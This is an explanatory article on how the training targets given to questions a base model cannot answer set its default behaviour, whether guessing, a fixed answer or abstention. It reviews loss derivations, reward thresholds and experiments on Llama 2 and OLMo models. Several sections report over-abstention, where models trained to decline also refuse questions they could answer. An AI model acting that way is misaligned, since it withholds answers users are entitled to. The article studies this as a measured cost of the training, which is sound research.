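# Controlling hallucination through the training targets of questions a language model cannot answer

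## Finetuning, hallucination and questions the model cannot answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one, appends it, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. Most of their answers to everyday factual questions are right, but some are hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong, often with invented names, dates or titles. The wording of a hallucination doesn't distinguish it from a correct answer, so a reader who does not already know the fact is unlikely to notice the error.

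The problem has persisted through several generations of models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, the most accurate model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. If both count equally, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. The two models, from the same year, thus behave very differently on questions they cannot answer.

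A model's default answer is what it tends to output when it cannot answer a question, whatever the question is about. Since 2023, a line of research has traced the default answer to one small part of training, the examples that ask for facts the model never learned. If that is correct, developers could set the default by choosing the target answers in those examples.

### From raw text to a chat assistant

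Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the procedure. At every position in a text, the model predicts the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. During pretraining, the model acquires facts only by learning to predict texts that state them, which requires giving a high probability to the right name or number.

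The result is a base model, which writes fluently but is poor at conversation. In a note on reinforcement learning, Yoav Goldberg (2023) pointed out that a base model may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark on why the question matters, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant by finetuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective body of data. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to reproduce that response, using the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to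 predict the scores and use its predictions instead. The response or score that training assigns to an example is its target.

The order of the stages is fairly standard. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models from the research institute AI2, describes training a base model, then applying SFT, then preference tuning (in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses), then RL. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) reports 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining text and about 2.15 million SFT examples. Even if each example had a thousand tokens, which is a guess, pretraining would use about 2,700 times as many tokens as SFT.

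### One question, followed through

Open Assistant is a public collection of crowd-sourced conversations that researchers use for SFT. In one conversation, a user quotes a verse about the sun being up and the sky being blue, and asks for the song and its author. The response correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, written by John Lennon. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, on 3,468 examples from this collection. Before any finetuning, they asked the base model five differently worded questions about the verse and sampled two answers to each. All ten answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2.

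The same base model consistently connected the title "Dear Prudence" with the Beatles, so it had learned about the song and the band in pretraining but failed to get from the verse to the title. SFT on the original response then pushes the model to write "Dear Prudence" where it gives "Beautiful Day" a high probability.

If the training succeeds and a user later types the same question, the model may well reproduce the right answer by rote. But users mostly ask questions that are not in the training set. When Becker and colleagues asked their finetuned model for a biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer, it described a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm in 1989, who had won a television talent show and finished tenth at Eurovision. Their automatic fact-checker found 21 of the 22 claims false. One example about a song did not cause this, and the base model guesses too, as the U2 answers show.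 But finetuning gave the model several thousand demonstrations of full, confident responses, some of them to questions where the model could only guess.

### What a base model knows

A model "knows" a fact if it reliably produces the fact when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time in at least one of two tasks that supply the passage where the fact originally appeared. It knows the fact only if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions, which vary the wording and ask about the fact in both directions. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when the question starts from the club.

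GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Pretraining covers sources like Wikipedia best, so the share of facts that are not encoded is surely higher for obscure material.

A question counts as unfamiliar when it needs knowledge that the base model lacks *or cannot produce*. The verse from "Dear Prudence" is unfamiliar to Qwen3-4B-Base even if the model's parameters contain some trace of the connection. Whether a question is unfamiliar depends on the model and on how the model is asked. A question can be unfamiliar to a model that must answer at once but familiar to the same model when it reasons first.

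### Unfamiliar facts in the training data

People who write finetuning responses draw on their own knowledge, or look things up, without knowing what the model has learned. Having a stronger model write the responses doesn't help either. By 2023 it was already common to finetune publicly available base models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, and Goldberg observed that the two models have probably learned different facts. The finetuned model then learns to state things it has no basis for. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the GPT model declined them.

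Becker and colleagues measured how common this is in the Open Assistant examples. They split the responses into 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 depended on factual or procedural knowledge, and tested each of those against the base model the same way they had tested the song. About 21% were unfamiliar to Qwen3-4B-Base, and 19% to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The figure is probably a little high, since it includes several hundred claims that at least six of the ten sampled answers supported. Even so, perhaps one in five factual claims in ordinary crowd-written data requires knowledge that these small models lack.

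Such an example teaches the model two things at once, which Becker and colleagues call "two intertwined signals". One is the fact, and the other is a way of responding, which is to name a song and its author without expressing doubt. When the base model already knows the fact, the two signals are consistent, and the model learns to put its knowledge in the form of an answer. When it does not, the fact is connected to little that the model knows and concerns only one song, while the way of responding recurs across many examples. The model can then respond in the same way about an archer it has barely encountered.

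### How the idea developed

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) dealt with training by imitation in general, of which SFT is one case. A human demonstrator often knows something that the model does not, and acts on it. Write *h* for the missing piece of information and *x* for what the demonstrator does. A model that imitates without access to *h* has to match

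P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h),

and drawing *x* from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, according to the model's prior beliefs, and then acting as if one had observed it. A perfect imitator that lacks the information is therefore a confident guesser. Gao added that the failure is silent, because nothing in the output signals that a guess took place.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and finetuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. Finetuning on a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to answer correctly, because "sci-fi" is already in the graph. But if the graph doesn't contain "Solo", the title of the spin-off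 film about Han Solo, finetuning on a question that asks for it teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's output to hallucinate more for the same reason. He proposed using supervised examples to show the model how to express uncertainty, and RL to teach it when to do so.

Goldberg's note, from the same month, credited Schulman and spelled out the argument. It concerns only requests that draw on the model's internal knowledge, not summaries of a supplied text or fiction. If the model knows the answer, SFT strengthens the right link between question and answer. If it does not, the model may memorise that one pair, which is harmless but useless, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong, since how often a model memorises and how often it generalises is an empirical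 question. Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require RL, where invented answers earn low scores in the long run, but conceded that abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge) is hard to teach with either method. In SFT the trainer cannot tell which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", and in RL the model may never give that answer, so the scorer has no chance to reward it.

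This reasoning assumes that the trainer doesn't know what the model knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave the base model each question along with a few solved examples, and treated the question as unfamiliar if the model answered badly enough. A trainer who has identified the unfamiliar examples can choose their targets. Kang and colleagues argued from the finetuning loss, and from experiments on quiz questions, that a finetuned model responds to unfamiliar questions in the way its unfamiliar finetuning examples taught it. Guessing then looks less like a defect of SFT than like one of several behaviors the trainer can choose.

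Kang and colleagues released the preprint in March 2024 and published the work at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They finetuned models for single tasks, such as writing biographies, rather than for general conversation, and they left open what happens with questions about facts a model has only partly learned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) develops a competing explanation for hallucination after finetuning, in which new facts interfere with facts the model had already stored.

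### The proposal as a chain of premises

This history led to a proposal to find the unfamiliar examples, give them targets that express the desired default, and finetune as usual. The default could be a spread of guesses, one fixed answer, or "I don't know". The method works only if five assumptions hold, and the evidence on each follows.

1. Developers can identify the unfamiliar examples in their data. Otherwise "I don't know" ends up as the target for questions the model could have answered, and invented facts stay in the data.
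2. The model forms a default answer from the targets of those examples, instead of memorising them one by one.
3. The default appears on new unfamiliar questions, including questions about subjects that the finetuning data never touched.
4. Questions the model can answer stay intact. A model that abstains on them suffers from over-abstention, and its coverage, the share of questions it still answers, shrinks.
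5. The default survives later use and training, which for a commercial assistant means further rounds of finetuning and RL, and users who phrase things in ways the developers did not foresee.

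## The claim that a model falls back on what its unfamiliar examples taught it

The proposal depends most of all on the assumption that a model forms a default answer from the targets of its unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues based their argument for it on the total loss over those examples. Where the base model has no link between question and answer for finetuning to strengthen, the training algorithm can still lower that loss by moving the model towards one prediction for all unfamiliar questions, namely the prediction that costs least on average. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

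P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_{i in D_unf} L(P(y), s_i).

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, s_i is the target of example i, and L is the loss. The expression gives the probability distribution P over responses y that minimizes the summed loss. The questions do not appear in the expression, so only the targets matter.

They hypothesise that the model learns to output P_unf on its unfamiliar examples during finetuning, and later outputs P_unf on unfamiliar questions it has never seen. The formula applies only to the first part. The second part is a claim about generalisation, which no argument from the training loss can settle because that loss covers only the training examples.

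### The best fixed prediction under likelihood training

In SFT the loss is the cross-entropy. Suppose that a share q_k of the unfamiliar examples has target k, and that the model gives target k the probability p_k on all of them. The average loss is then

−Σ_k q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first term, the entropy of the targets, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best fixed prediction therefore gives each target a probability equal to its frequency.

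If the unfamiliar targets in a multiple-choice task are spread equally over the letters A to D, the best fixed prediction gives each letter a probability of a quarter, for a loss of 1.39 per example. If half the targets are B and half are C, the best fixed prediction gives those two letters a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69. A model that kept to a quarter each would still have a loss of 1.39, so training pushes it towards B and C. If every unfamiliar target is "I don't know", the model can give that response a probability of one, for a loss of zero. Memorising the individual examples could not lower the loss any further, so training does not push the model to memorise them.

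The same algebra holds for any group of examples that the model cannot tell apart. A model that reads "Which river flows through..." and cannot retrieve the river can still tell from the question that the answer is a river, so its best prediction is a probability distribution over rivers rather than over all the answers in its training data. The invented life of Maja Jager was structured like a real biography for the same reason.

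The derivation also assumes that the model can distinguish unfamiliar examples from familiar ones. If it could not, it would learn one blend of all the targets. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the internal representations of language models carried some information about their uncertainty. Only an experiment can show whether that signal is strong enough for finetuning to use.

### The best fixed action under rewards

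In RL the supervision is a score, so the best fixed behavior is the one with the highest average score over the unfamiliar examples. If the model takes action *a* with probability p(a), and the action earns R(a) on average, the expected reward is Σ_a p(a) R(a). Moving probability from a worse action to a better one always raises this sum. The optimum therefore puts all the probability on the best action, or spreads it only among actions tied for best. SFT instead trains the model to reproduce the mix of targets in the data.

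In one of their experiments, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, on questions with four options. A model with no idea is right a quarter of the time, so a blind guess earns

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

Guessing is better than abstaining by 1.25 points if abstention also scores −3, but worse by 1.75 if abstention scores 0. The model is equally likely to guess correctly in both cases, so whether it should guess or abstain depends on the score for abstaining.

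For the general rule, let a correct answer earn *a*, a wrong answer −*b* and abstention *c*, and let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns pa − (1 − p)b on average. This exceeds *c* when

p > (b + c) / (a + b).

If a correct answer scores +2, a wrong answer −3 and an abstention 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.6. A model that has ruled out two of the four options, and so has an even chance, should still abstain, because answering would score −0.5 on average. If abstaining also scores −3, any chance of being right justifies an answer.

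Several later papers use special cases of this rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) sets the reward for a correct answer to 1 and for abstention to 0, which gives a threshold of b/(1 + b). *TIAR* (2026) works out a threshold of one half for the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970.

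The threshold determines which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behavior. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this directly on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with school-level word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong number. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times the break-even value, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose during training and within 40 steps had passed the 75% that this penalty requires. At four times the break-even value, it needed 90% accuracy but reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and in both runs it stopped answering within 80 steps.

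These are problems to solve rather than facts to recall, but two lessons carry over to recall. The model's chance of being right can change during RL, since it may improve at the task. The model also seems to have applied the threshold to the problems as a whole, when the best policy would have been to keep answering those it could reliably solve. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) attributes this kind of spill-over to a bias that all prompts share.

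### The optimal constant solution

The idea of a fallback prediction predates the work on language models. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied mostly image networks. They defined the optimal constant solution as the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i).

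This is the blind guess computed over all N training examples. It equals the label frequencies for a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, and the average label for a network that predicts a number under squared error.

In the 2023 experiments, researchers gave trained networks inputs that were less and less like the training data, such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, and blurred faces. They measured the difference by training a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the old ones, with scores running from 0.5 if it could not to 1 if it always could. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution as the score rose. For example, a classifier's predictions moved towards the overall label frequencies.

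They also proposed a mechanism. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the signal from an unfamiliar input shrank as it passed through the later layers, because it overlapped little with the patterns those layers had learned to respond to. The output therefore came mostly from the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers computed the network's output from these constants alone, it was very close to the optimal constant solution.

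The paper then used this effect in a task that involved classifying images into ten classes, with a reward of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always guessing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. One system used a network trained to predict the reward of each action, and took the action with the highest predicted reward. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstention, so the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, even on very noisy images. The right action in its training data was always a class, so its predictions drifted towards a constant that gave abstention zero probability. The two systems earned similar rewards on ordinary images, but the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the images became less familiar.

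The 2023 paper lists some exceptions to this effect. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. One type of noise did the same in a network that estimates people's ages, which predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The researchers said they could not yet predict when reversion would occur. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points to the architecture, since a network with a few inputs and an unbounded numerical output produces extreme values instead of reverting. It adds that reversion can be the more dangerous behavior, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

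### What networks learn first

A constant is the best prediction only among those that ignore the question. A model with billions of parameters can do better by memorising every question and its answer, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why training would produce the constant. One reason is that networks learn the constant before they memorise the answers.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for deep linear networks, which are simplified by having no nonlinear steps between layers. These networks learn each component of the solution at a speed set by its strength in the data. A bias term strengthens the component that all examples share, so the network learns the average output before it learns to distinguish the inputs. Convolutional networks trained on digits and photographs went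 through the same phase, as did people who learned the same categories over three days.

Something similar happens in language models. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model (44 million parameters) on invented biographies that gave each person attributes such as a birthplace, university and employer. The model first learned the overall distribution of the values, such as how often each university occurs. Its loss then plateaued at exactly the level of an ideal model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The plateau lasted longer when the data contained more people. The model learned who had studied where only after the plateau. A finetuning run that ends before the model has memorised its unfamiliar examples should therefore leave it near the blind guess.

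In the same experiment, once the model had started to learn individuals, Zucchet and colleagues tested it on people who were not in its training data. However, it did not go back to the overall frequencies, but gave wrong values with too much confidence, although with less than it showed for people it had seen. A model thus does not automatically return to a sensible spread, even if it produced that spread earlier in training. One possible explanation is that, by then, the spread was still the best prediction for hardly any training examples, so training no longer maintained it. If so, unfamiliar examples in finetuning would matter because they show the model what to output when recall fails. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this explanation.

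### What pretraining changes

In a network without pretraining, the constant prediction it falls back on reflects the whole training set. Kang and colleagues argued that finetuning a language model is different because the base model can already answer some of the questions. For those, it can make better predictions than a constant, so the constant only has to fit the questions it cannot answer. The default could then be adjusted by changing only these unfamiliar examples.

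Pretraining also changes what it means for an input to be far from the training data. A noisy photograph looks unusual, but a question about an obscure archer looks just like one about a famous archer, and the only difference is whether the base model has the facts. Kang and colleagues separated unfamiliar style from missing knowledge by testing their models on held-out questions from the finetuning datasets, so the style was familiar and only the knowledge could be missing. Their experiments on language models recorded outputs and did not examine the layers, so it is unclear whether the shrinking-signal mechanism applies here.

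### The experiments on Llama 2

Kang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They varied only the targets of the unfamiliar examples between runs. The datasets were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short open answers.

For MMLU, they scored each question by the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which corresponds to a probability below about 70%. This definition is broad, since it includes questions where the model gives the correct letter a probability of 65%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They then balanced the data so that half the finetuning examples were unfamiliar.

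In one run, the targets were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both halves. In the other, only the familiar targets were spread evenly, and the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached a quarter for each letter, and the second's approached one half for B and one half for C. Kang and colleagues plotted the test questions separately by correct letter, so the drift towards B and C is visible even when the answer was A or D.

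The second run is more informative. The first result could be explained without the unfamiliar examples, since a model that had simply lost confidence would also spread its predictions evenly. A preference for B and C can't be explained that way, and it matches the frequencies that the derivation predicts.

For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers per question from the base model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three sets of targets:

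- the true answer for every question;
- the true answer for familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones;
- "I don't know" for a random subset of the questions and the true answer for the rest, with as many "I don't know" targets as in the second set.

The model trained on true answers for every example gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples said "I don't know" more often instead. Both models were mostly right on familiar questions.

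The third set of targets is a control, with "I don't know" placed at random. The model trained on it gave the same mix of responses whether the test questions were familiar or not. Random placement would have worked as well if only the number of "I don't know" targets mattered, or if a model that had learned the phrase used it whenever a question was hard. The result is expected from the loss. If, say, 40% of the targets are "I don't know" and their placement is random, the phrase makes up 40% of the targets for familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so the best prediction is the same for both. Such a model also declines many questions that it could have answered. The comparison shows that the base model has a signal about which questions it can answer, and that finetuning can tie a response to that signal when the targets line up with it.

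It does not show what the signal consists of. TriviaQA questions are surely harder on some topics than on others, and a model could learn to abstain on the harder topics instead of checking whether it can recall the answer. Test questions from the same dataset would not reveal the difference.

The RL runs used the reward schemes from the derivation, with +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstention. They were trained with PPO, which raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps. Before RL, an SFT stage taught the TriviaQA model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time and the MMLU model to choose a fifth option, E, half of the time. This removes one of the difficulties Goldberg described, that a scorer cannot reward an abstention that never occurs.

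As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more and more when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained more and more when it was 0. The TriviaQA result with the −3 reward is a little surprising, because the incentive to guess is so small. If a guess at an open question has a 1% chance of being right, it earns −2.95 on average, only 0.05 points more than abstaining. That difference is easy to miss among noisy rewards, and what the model had learned in the SFT stage may have helped to keep it guessing.

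Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, and again when they repeated the TriviaQA SFT and RL runs with Mistral 7B, another open model. The evidence is consistent but narrow. The error bars on the MMLU plots show variation between test questions, not between training runs. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That may make it harder for a model to memorise unfamiliar examples, and so favour the blind guess. Each model also learned only one task.

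Kang and colleagues concede that the account leaves out partly familiar questions, and the thresholds show how much this matters. If the base model gets a TriviaQA question right in 5 of 12 samples, the SFT rule labels the question unfamiliar and trains the model to abstain, although it would have been right about 42% of the time. If the model gets 6 of 12 right, the target is the true answer. Under the reward scheme with a threshold of 0.6, however, a model with that same 50% chance of being right should abstain. The blind guess does not account for such cases, because the model has some information about the answer and the best prediction depends on how much.

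### Rewriting a small part of a finetuning set

Kang and colleagues worked with a 2023 model and with data in which they had sorted every example. More recently, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues started from a general finetuning set and changed a small part of it. They used 64,000 examples from the data that AI2 prepared for its OLMo 2 models to train four open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

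Luo and colleagues chose which examples to change using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's behavior would shift if one training example counted slightly more in the loss. They represented the behavior of interest, abstention, by 300 questions, each with a short response that declines to answer. They ranked all 64,000 examples by their estimated effect on the probability of these responses and took the top and bottom 1,600, each 2.5% of the data. According to the estimate, the top examples encourage abstention and the bottom ones discourage it. One of the bottom examples was a question on whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and its original response confidently compared them.

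They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. The new responses were either general statements of inability to answer, drawn from a pool of 80, or statements agreeing to comply. After each change, they retrained each model from its base version with the same settings and data order. A judge model decided whether the retrained models abstained on test questions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that mixes questions a model should decline with ordinary ones.

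Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had a small, erratic effect on abstention, sometimes in the opposite direction from the estimate. Rewriting them had a clear effect in both directions. The table shows how often a model abstained on questions it should have declined, after rewriting towards abstention.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | 1,600 top-ranked rewritten | 1,600 bottom-ranked rewritten |
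|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The better of the two selections raised abstention by 14 to 21 points, while random rewriting raised it by at most about 5. As in the TriviaQA control, the number of abstaining targets was the same in each case, and their effect depended on which questions they were paired with. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of rewritten examples between 800 and 3,200, rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. This was not true of deleting examples or giving them extra weight.

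The frequency argument explains part of the difference between rewriting and reweighting. Suppose 4,000 examples look alike to the model and 1,000 of them, or 25%, have an abstaining target. Deleting 1,600 of the others raises that share to 42%. Rewriting those 1,600 to abstain raises it to 65%, because each change removes a confident answer and adds an abstention. By this argument, deletion should still have some effect, but in these models it often had no visible effect. The selected examples may be a small part of the group that shapes the behavior, so that removing them leaves many similar ones in place.

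After Luo and colleagues rewrote the bottom-ranked examples, the models also became more inclined to abstain on questions with good answers. The share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% for OLMo2-7B and from 75% to 64% for Qwen3.5-2B. Overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain hardly changed. Luo and colleagues also tested the smallest model on general reasoning and common sense, and its scores fell little or not at all.

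The effect was also strongest on the kinds of question that had guided the selection, which were questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. It was much weaker on questions that leave out necessary context, where rewriting random examples often did better. A default learned from one kind of question did not simply spread to all the others.

A more basic limitation of the study as evidence for the claim about unfamiliar examples is that its questions are unanswerable rather than unfamiliar. One of the 300 asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. No model can answer that, however much text it was trained on, and the wording alone makes this clear. An unfamiliar question has an answer, which a larger model may well be able to give, and its wording need not show that this particular model can't. A model could learn to decline questions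 about the distant future without drawing on its own knowledge.

Luo and colleagues did not measure what their base models knew or account for it in their ranking. Many of the examples the ranking picked out involve questions that have no answer, which makes sense given the 300 questions used for the ranking. Their results are good evidence that changing a few targets can shift how often a newer model abstains after training on a broad mixture of tasks, a setting Kang and colleagues had not tried. Only the Llama 2 and Mistral experiments linked the change to what the base model could recall.

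## Spread labels, fixed answers and abstention as targets

If the targets of the unfamiliar examples set the default, a developer has to decide what those targets should be. There are five main options:

- spread labels, which divide the unfamiliar examples evenly among the possible answers;
- a fixed answer, or a fixed pair of answers, for all of them;
- a sentence such as "I don't know";
- a special token, added to the model's vocabulary, that stands for missing knowledge;
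- no target, because the developer leaves the examples out of the finetuning data.

In experiments by Kang and colleagues, Llama 2 learned all three kinds of target (a spread of labels, a fixed pair of answers, and "I don't know"), so the choice among them depends mostly on what happens when people use the answers.

### One test, several defaults

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and each letter is the right answer 25 times. The model knows the answers to 60 questions, 15 for each letter, and gets them all right. It has no information about the other 40 and uses its default, which it has learned perfectly.

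With spread labels, the model picks each letter for 10 of the 40 unfamiliar questions. A quarter of the 40 guesses are right, which brings the total to 70 correct answers. The model answers A 25 times, 15 from knowledge and 10 as guesses, and on average 17.5 of those answers are right. Its accuracy is therefore 70% for A, and it is the same for every other letter.

With a default of half B and half C, the model guesses each of those letters 20 times. A quarter of the guesses are right again, so it also scores 70. But it outputs A or D only when it knows the answer, so those answers are always right. It outputs B 35 times and is right on 20 of them (57%), and the same goes for C. A model that abstains on the 40 unfamiliar questions gets 60 right and none wrong.

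| Default | Correct | Wrong | Declined | How often each letter is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over A to D | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% for every letter |
| Half B, half C | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% for A and D, 57% for B and C |
| Always B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% for A, C and D, 45% for B |
| "I don't know" or a special token | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% for every letter |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy ranks the three guessing models equally, and all of them above the one that abstains. But someone who has to find the 30 wrong answers would need to check all 100 answers with the spread default, 70 with the B and C default, and 55 with the always-B default. A fixed default is easier to detect when it is the right answer to fewer known questions. "I don't know" is the extreme case, because it is a fixed answer that is never the right answer to a known question.

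### Detecting a default by asking again

The comparison changes if the person can ask the same question several times or see the model's probabilities. A single answer of A could come from a model that is almost certain of A or from one that gives all four letters the same probability, as *SAGE* (2026) points out in an analysis of training models to express uncertainty. Five samples are usually enough to tell these two models apart. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives the same letter five times in a row with probability 4 × (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 256. For a model that defaults to half B and half C, the probability is 1 in 16. A model that always says B when it doesn't know will say B all five times, so its samples look the same as when it knows that B is right.

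Semantic entropy, a common method of detecting hallucinations, relies on this principle. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper separates these from cases where a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

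Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this distinction matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from several open models, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. They scored detection methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.79 on the self-consistent errors, and 0.85 with the help of a second model's internal states. The second model helps because different models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

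Tan and colleagues did not train these errors into the models and say the cause is unclear. But training a model to give a fixed default answer would produce the same kind of error and remove the easiest way for an outsider to detect it.

A spread default keeps this advantage only if the sampled answers are spread too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test where the prompt asked for an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, and the model gave the same number in 94% of 200 calls. The result does not directly apply here, because the spread was requested in a prompt and not learned from training targets. But if later training narrowed a learned spread in the same way, the model would give the same letter each time a question was repeated, and the spread default would look like a fixed one.

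### Closed and open questions

Spreading works for multiple-choice questions because every question has the same short list of possible answer letters. If the correct answers in a dataset are balanced across the letters, the unfamiliar examples already have a spread of targets, so a developer does not need to relabel them.

If each unfamiliar example has a single letter as its target, a model can get a lower loss than the blind guess by memorising the letters. If the target is a probability of one quarter for each of the four letters, memorising gains nothing because the blind guess already has the lowest possible loss. Memorising also gains nothing when the target is "I don't know".

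An open question, such as who wrote a song, has no such list of possible answers. A developer could keep the true answers as targets, and these form a kind of spread because each example names a different person. A model that learns this spread produces varied, plausible inventions. Two users who ask about the same obscure song may get different songwriters, and neither will see the other's answer. Long answers make this worse. If a biography has ten details the model has to guess, each with a one in ten chance of being right, nine will be wrong on average.

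Narrowing the range of guesses can also lose valid answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) summarises proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid outputs or loses part of the range of valid ones. For open questions, spreading guesses by default is thus mainly useful as input to a detector such as semantic entropy, and it doesn't help a reader who sees only one answer.

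### Tests of softened labels

The closest established technique is label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target probability from the right token and divides it equally among all tokens. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the right token gets a target probability of 1 − β + β/K and each of the others gets β/K. If K is 4 and β is 1, this is the spread label for a four-option multiple-choice question.

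In practice β is small, K is the size of the whole vocabulary, and the smoothing applies to every example, including those the model knows. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a target probability of one in a million. If the right year is 1989, "1988" gets the same probability as "banana", so the target contains no information about which wrong answers are plausible.

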